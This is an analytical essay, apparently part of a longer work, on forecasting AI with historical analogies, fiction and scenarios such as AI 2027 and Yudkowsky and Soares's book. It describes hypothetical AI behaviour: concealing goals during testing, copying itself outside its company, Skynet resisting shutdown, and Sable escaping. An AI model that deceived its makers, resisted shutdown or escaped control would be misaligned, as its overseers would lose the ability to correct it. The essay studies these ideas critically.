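Two of the past cases, the Baruch Plan and the IAEA's inspections (known as safeguards), appeared earlier. The other two are treaties on non-nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in violation of it, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites.

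| Past case | Inspections accepted? | First set of scores | Second set of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No | 8 | 4 |
| Nuclear safeguards | Yes | 5 | 7 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | 6 | 4 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | 4 | 7 |
| Share of points for "yes" | | 9/23 = 39% | 14/22 = 64% |

The share is the sum of the scores for the cases in which countries accepted inspections, divided by the total of all the scores. The first set of scores gives (5 + 4) / (8 + 5 + 6 + 4), or 39 per cent, and the second gives (7 + 7) / (4 + 7 + 4 + 7), or 64 per cent. Under the simpler rule of following the most similar case, the answer also changes, from "no" to "yes".

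A reasonable person could defend either set. A defender of the first might say that AI, like the bomb in 1946, offers a decisive advantage to whoever leads, and that AI research, like biology, is done in ordinary laboratories where outsiders cannot easily tell harmless work from dangerous work. A defender of the second might answer that Baruch wanted an international body to own the technology, and that inspecting AI training would not require this. Large training runs also depend on chips and electricity, which inspectors could measure much as they measure nuclear material, and the chemical industry shows that private companies can admit inspectors without losing their trade secrets.

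The history is the same in both columns. The two people's answers differ by 25 percentage points because they disagree about what AI training is like, which is largely what they were arguing about before they looked at any history.

Recording the outcomes also takes judgement. The table counts nuclear safeguards as a "yes", although the recognised nuclear powers accepted inspections only at civilian sites of their choosing. Counting that case as a "no" would reduce the shares to 17 and 32 per cent. The shares also depend on which cases are included. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their missile bases. Adding that treaty to the first column as a "yes" with a score of 6 would raise the column's share from 39 to 52 per cent.

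These figures can help show where two people disagree, but none of them is the probability of an agreement. If they mainly disagree about whether inspectors could verify a training run, engineers can test that by trying to hide one from a team of inspectors in a cooperating company's data centre. If they mainly disagree about whether Washington and Beijing would ever admit inspectors, the test can't settle the question, though finding the hidden run would remove one excuse for refusing.

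## Fiction and scenarios as forecasts of AI, 2007 to 2026

Structured analogies require past cases with known outcomes, and no past case involves a superintelligence. Novels and films can seem like such cases, although writers made up their causes and results, unlike those of the Korean War. In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, an American defence computer called Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war on 29 August 1997 and sends armed robots after the survivors.

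When Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argued that this was a bad place to start, even for people who knew the stories were invented. Fictional evidence means events in a story that someone treats as evidence of what is likely to happen. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003.

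### A single line through the future

A forecaster can put 30 per cent on one outcome and 20 per cent on another, or admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to choose one outcome because nobody would read a whole novel that gave the odds of each. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent.

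Fiction writers also choose outcomes for dramatic effect. Yudkowsky quoted Nick Bostrom's 2002 remark that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly dying out without warning, though this may be much more likely than humans defeating an army of robots. The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold made a similar point when the magazine Nautilus asked six science fiction writers about their influence on technology. She called science fiction useful brainstorming but said the fiction part "rewards maximizing drama, not sensible, prudent problem solving."

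Yudkowsky thought viewers treated *The Terminator* more like a historical case from somewhere else. Few viewers take such films as prophecy, and he noted that people who had seen this one did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997. But when they hear a proposal to build a very intelligent AI, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in the film, as if recalling the fall of an Italian city in the fourteenth century.

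A historical analogy relies on the claim that X led to Y, which anyone can check. In a fictional analogy, X led to Y because the writer chose that outcome, so even if the present matched X perfectly, that would not be evidence that Y will follow.

Yudkowsky had once treated fiction as evidence himself. In a discussion of whether brain implants would make people much more intelligent, someone pointed out that the most advanced character in one of Vernor Vinge's novels did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional man's injuries.

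A story can narrow a discussion even among people who reject it. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy, and anyone who picks one accepts that those are the choices. Someone who argues against the future in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, is still discussing capsules rather than what kinds of mind engineers could build or what people could do beforehand. Psychologists call such a starting point an anchor, because people tend not to move far enough away from it.

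Yudkowsky described the evidence needed to establish a particular future in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If a future as specific as *The Matrix* takes about 100 bits, to use an illustrative figure, nearly all of them are needed just to show that it deserves attention among the huge number of other futures. Someone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has assumed that it deserves attention without having that evidence. The argument applies to any detailed story.

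Yudkowsky's claim that films strongly affect people is less secure. He reasoned that if glimpsing a single word can change someone's estimate of a probability, a two-hour film must have a much larger effect. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known results of that kind, and he did not measure the effect of any film.

### Why extra detail makes a story feel likelier

Adding an event to a story cannot make the story more probable, because the added event also has to happen. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested for it with 115 professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and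 the two countries were then to break off relations.

Every future that fits the second question also fits the first, so the second estimate should have been no higher. The average estimates were 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the break together. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

A story about an AI catastrophe might run as follows:

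1. A company builds an AI that can do most research without help.
2. The AI has a goal that its makers did not intend.
3. It conceals this goal during testing.
4. It copies itself onto computers outside the company.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the steps before it have happened. The chance of the whole story is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent. A reader who finds every step likely may think the ending is likely too. A novelist might add a sixth step to make the plot more convincing, but if that step also had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of the whole story would fall to about 26 per cent.

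The same arithmetic can mislead a sceptic, because a catastrophe could happen in more than one way. If there were four independent ways, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. Someone who shows that a novel's plot is improbable has therefore shown very little about the overall danger. One can also make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and forgetting that the early ones make the later ones more likely.

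### What experiments on the public have found

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call these weapons "killer robots". Opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of exploiting films to frighten people. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. ICDS (2018), an Estonian research centre, quotes him as being "continually struck" by how much the *Terminator* films influence the debate, and wondering whether people would fear such weapons without the films.

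The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects views on autonomous weapons by surveying a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. As they explain on the website Good Authority, they asked which science fiction films and series people had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered them afterwards. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

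Neither the label nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter could not control how much science fiction people had seen, so the link with viewing habits may only show that people who like these films also tend to oppose the weapons for other reasons. The effect of the reminder on the most devoted viewers is better evidence that films influence opinion, though it comes from a small part of the sample.

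When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Scharre may still be right about the officials and campaigners he met, since people who debate autonomous weapons for a living could well include more science fiction fans than the public does.

More recent work suggests that a text can change people's views of AI within an hour. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. Most read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, written either in language that made the software sound human ("how they think") or in plainer terms ("the mechanisms behind them"). The wording made little or no difference to their opinions.

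Another 97 people in the sample read published warnings about catastrophic harm, one of which compared AI with nuclear weapons. Their views shifted substantially, and they began to describe AI in more human terms. These warnings were non-fiction, and the researchers measured opinions straight after the reading. But the result makes it harder to dismiss Young and Carpenter's findings by arguing that nothing could change people's minds in a survey.

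Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a stronger treatment in *The As-If Machine* (2026). Some participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives in a future shaped by a particular policy. Others read an expert's short account of the same topic, or wrote with the AI about something unrelated. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about American science funding, and the other, with 894, was about protecting satellites from hackers. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the personal stories changed people's answers than each alternative did.

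| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's account | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attitudes to policy | Expert's account | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Attitudes to policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but changed attitudes much more for satellites than for science funding. Neither topic was AI risk. The similar results in the first two rows are a reason for caution, because making different risks feel equally close does not help anyone judge which is more likely.

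Such changes may not last. *When can Fiction Change the World?*, a novelist's review of research, describes an experiment in which psychology students read *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a non-fiction book about food. Their opinions moved towards the book's, but a year later had mostly returned to those of other students. People who consider climate change a hoax seldom read novels about it, and those who do are not persuaded.

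All these experiments tested members of the public or students, not AI developers. The closest evidence on experts comes from Field's small trial, in which even Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario did not clearly change their views. The experts found Stuart Russell's essay on alignment the most convincing of the four texts, although the differences were small.

The novelist's review suggests why experts might resist such stories. People tend to recall films when they think about situations they have never experienced, such as a murder trial, but recall their own lives when they think about familiar ones, such as a road accident. The novelist, writing when OpenAI's GPT-3 was new, expected AI researchers to be hard to persuade because they saw every day how stupid AI was. AI has become far more capable since then, so daily experience now gives researchers less reason to dismiss these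 stories.

### *Mission: Impossible* at Camp David

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. The Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, he saw plenty more to worry about in the film.

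Reed's remark suggests that the film added to a worry Biden already had. The government was working on AI before the film opened in American cinemas in July 2023. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022. Biden's officials met the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023, and Biden discussed AI with outside experts in San Francisco in June. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and heard how software could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech.

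Biden's order required companies to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. It also dealt with discrimination, jobs and privacy, which have little to do with the Entity, the AI in *Mission: Impossible*. After *WarGames*, Ronald Reagan asked a general a question that started a review, but nobody has reported a similar question from Biden after *Mission: Impossible*. The film may have increased his interest in work his staff were already doing, and a president's interest can speed up such work, but no provision of the order is known to depend on the film.

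This is roughly what one should expect fiction to do well. A president must deal with hundreds of subjects, and a good film can make one of them hard to ignore. Fiction can also raise possibilities that officials have not considered. David Brin, another of the novelists in Nautilus, said that retired officers credit *Dr Strangelove*, *Fail-Safe* and *WarGames* with changes that helped prevent accidental war. A planner who has seen such a film can ask what would happen if an order could not be recalled, without believing that the plot is likely, but must then study the real command system to find the answer.

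Cory Doctorow, also a novelist, thinks science fiction is most useful when it makes people ask whom a machine serves. Readers can ask this about an invented company and then about a real one. But Doctorow shares Charles Stross's complaint that technology companies have mistaken such stories for plans.

Fiction may widen people's ideas of what can go wrong more than their ideas of what can go right. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none studying science or engineering. Half took part in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known, and half in 2024 and 2025. The researchers asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

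The students described bad futures easily, often with the help of films. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" They described good futures only vaguely, mentioning things like better healthcare and more security. They did not usually expect the films to come true, but many thought milder versions of the same problems might. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so people evidently pick up these images without seeking them out. Vicsek and Pinter worry that citizens who cannot picture a good future in detail will find it hard to demand one.

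### The complaint about *The Terminator*

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risk from AI is negligible, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote the article *Don't Fear the Terminator* in 2019. They argued that people and other animals want to dominate because evolution gave them a survival instinct. They concluded that AI has no such instinct, because it did not evolve, and that there is no reason to expect it to want power. They also argued that films have encouraged people to mistake intelligence for ambition.

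LeCun and Zador's argument is a good reply to *The Terminator*, in which Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, whether or not it has instincts. Many critics deny that real systems will pursue goals so persistently, but that is a separate argument about engineering. Someone who knows only the film may think that LeCun and Zador have answered Bostrom too.

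Researchers who worry about catastrophe often dislike the film too. Russell wrote in 2014 that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions." A machine with no hatred and no robot body could still be dangerous because it is very good at achieving the wrong goal. When a newspaper illustrates a report on his research with a red-eyed robot, readers can dismiss the research because the picture looks ridiculous.

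Critics more concerned with present harms complain that stories about rebellious machines distract from them. Both groups could be right, since a viewer who watches for an army of robots may overlook both a biased hiring program and a system that quietly pursues the wrong goal. But Good Authority's survey gives little support to the idea that the film controls public opinion. The film probably does more harm in conversations like the ones Yudkowsky described, where an expert with a few minutes to explain a danger spends them explaining that it is not Skynet.

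### *AI 2027* and its grades

A scenario is a detailed, dated account of a possible future that people can compare with events. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he correctly anticipated restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

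The five wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025 and asking what would follow from each. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played governments, companies and AI systems responding to one another. More than a hundred people commented on drafts. Supporting papers set out the forecasts behind the story, such as how much computing power companies would have.

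In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. By March 2027, OpenBrain's AI writes software better than the best human programmers. Later that year, the company finds signs that a newer system is working against it. In one ending, OpenBrain carries on because it fears losing the race, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and builds a system it can control, which leaves a small group with enormous power.

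Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. In the same interview he doubted that the United States could safely pause if China did not, so he evidently took the race with China at least as seriously as the scenario's warning. Yoshua Bengio also recommended the scenario, while noting that nobody can know the future.

Yudkowsky's objection also applies to *AI 2027*, which follows one storyline at a time and contains hundreds of details that cannot all be right. The title is misleading too, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 plausible but not more likely than not. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo thought AI was about as likely to reach the critical level after 2028 as before, and his co-authors tended to expect it later. If nothing dramatic happens by the end of 2027, many people will still conclude that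 they were wrong.

Unlike a film, *AI 2027* made numerical predictions. It predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The best models that summer solved about 75 per cent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared many such predictions with events and concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In a July 2026 note, they revised this to "more like 75%".

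In the scenario, the superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a constant 65 per cent of the predicted pace, those 23 months would become about 35, which gives March 2028. At 75 per cent they would become about 31, which gives November 2027. These dates are rough, because the scenario assumes that AI speeds up research more and more, and an early delay could postpone that acceleration.

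Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own work, and someone else might have chosen or weighted the measures differently. But they reported that they had predicted faster progress than occurred, which was an unflattering result. In November 2025 Kokotajlo also said publicly that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected the critical point around 2030. Screenwriters don't have to account for missed dates in this way, as when 1997 passed without the Skynet attack shown in film.

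Outsiders could also check the reasoning. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal examined the computer model behind the dates. He found that one of its assumed growth curves led to superhuman programmers within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. Lifland and his colleagues disputed some of his criticisms, accepted others and revised the model.

The grades cover only the most ordinary part of the scenario. A correct forecast of 2025 test scores is some evidence that the writers understand how quickly AI improves. It is much weaker evidence that an AI will deceive its makers in 2027 or kill people in 2030, because those events depend on different causes.

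### Arguing by parable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The book's chapters typically open with a parable, although Yudkowsky had warned people in 2007 not to begin with fiction.

In one story, gods compete by designing living things, and the others laugh at the one who made a weak, hairless ape. The ape's descendants go on to build weapons and fly to the Moon. In another story, intelligent birds feel strongly that a nest should contain a prime number of stones, and some of them assume that any sufficiently clever being would feel the same.

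The parable of the birds is a fair argument against the claim that a very intelligent machine would naturally discover what is good and do it. The birds are intelligent, but their intelligence does not make prime-numbered nests matter to anyone else. An invented example like this can cast doubt on the claim even if it is unlikely. But the parable cannot show how often training would produce an AI with alien values, or whether engineers could notice and correct them.

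The middle of the book tells a longer story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that built it and works towards human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one can sometimes predict an ending without predicting the steps, and they do not claim that events will happen this way. For example, anyone can predict that Stockfish, a powerful chess program, will beat an amateur, even though nobody can foresee every move.

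Their distinction is sound, and it answers the objection that Sable's story has too many steps to be probable. But people are confident that Stockfish will win because it has beaten human players in a great many games, and there is no such record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Confidence that a superintelligence would win has to come from arguments about how it would think and what it could do, and a story in which it wins doesn't strengthen those arguments.

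Several reviewers disliked this method. Adam Becker complained in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares had not made a scientific case for their conclusion. The philosopher William MacAskill thought they relied too much on the comparison between training and evolution. Alexander, who had worked on *AI 2027* and shared much of their worry, was more sympathetic to the argument. He found Sable's story less convincing, partly because it depends on a sudden technical breakthrough that puts one AI far ahead. *AI 2027* reaches a similar ending through many smaller advances.

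A reader of another of Yudkowsky's fictional dialogues accused him of generalising from fictional evidence, because he seemed to rely on the plot for points his argument had not proved. The criticism is fair whenever a writer uses an invented event to settle a disputed question. It applies less to the parable of the gods, which Yudkowsky and Soares introduce by saying that nothing like it ever happened. They use it to explain that an observer judging by claws and muscle would have missed what made humans powerful, which anyone can check against the history of our species.
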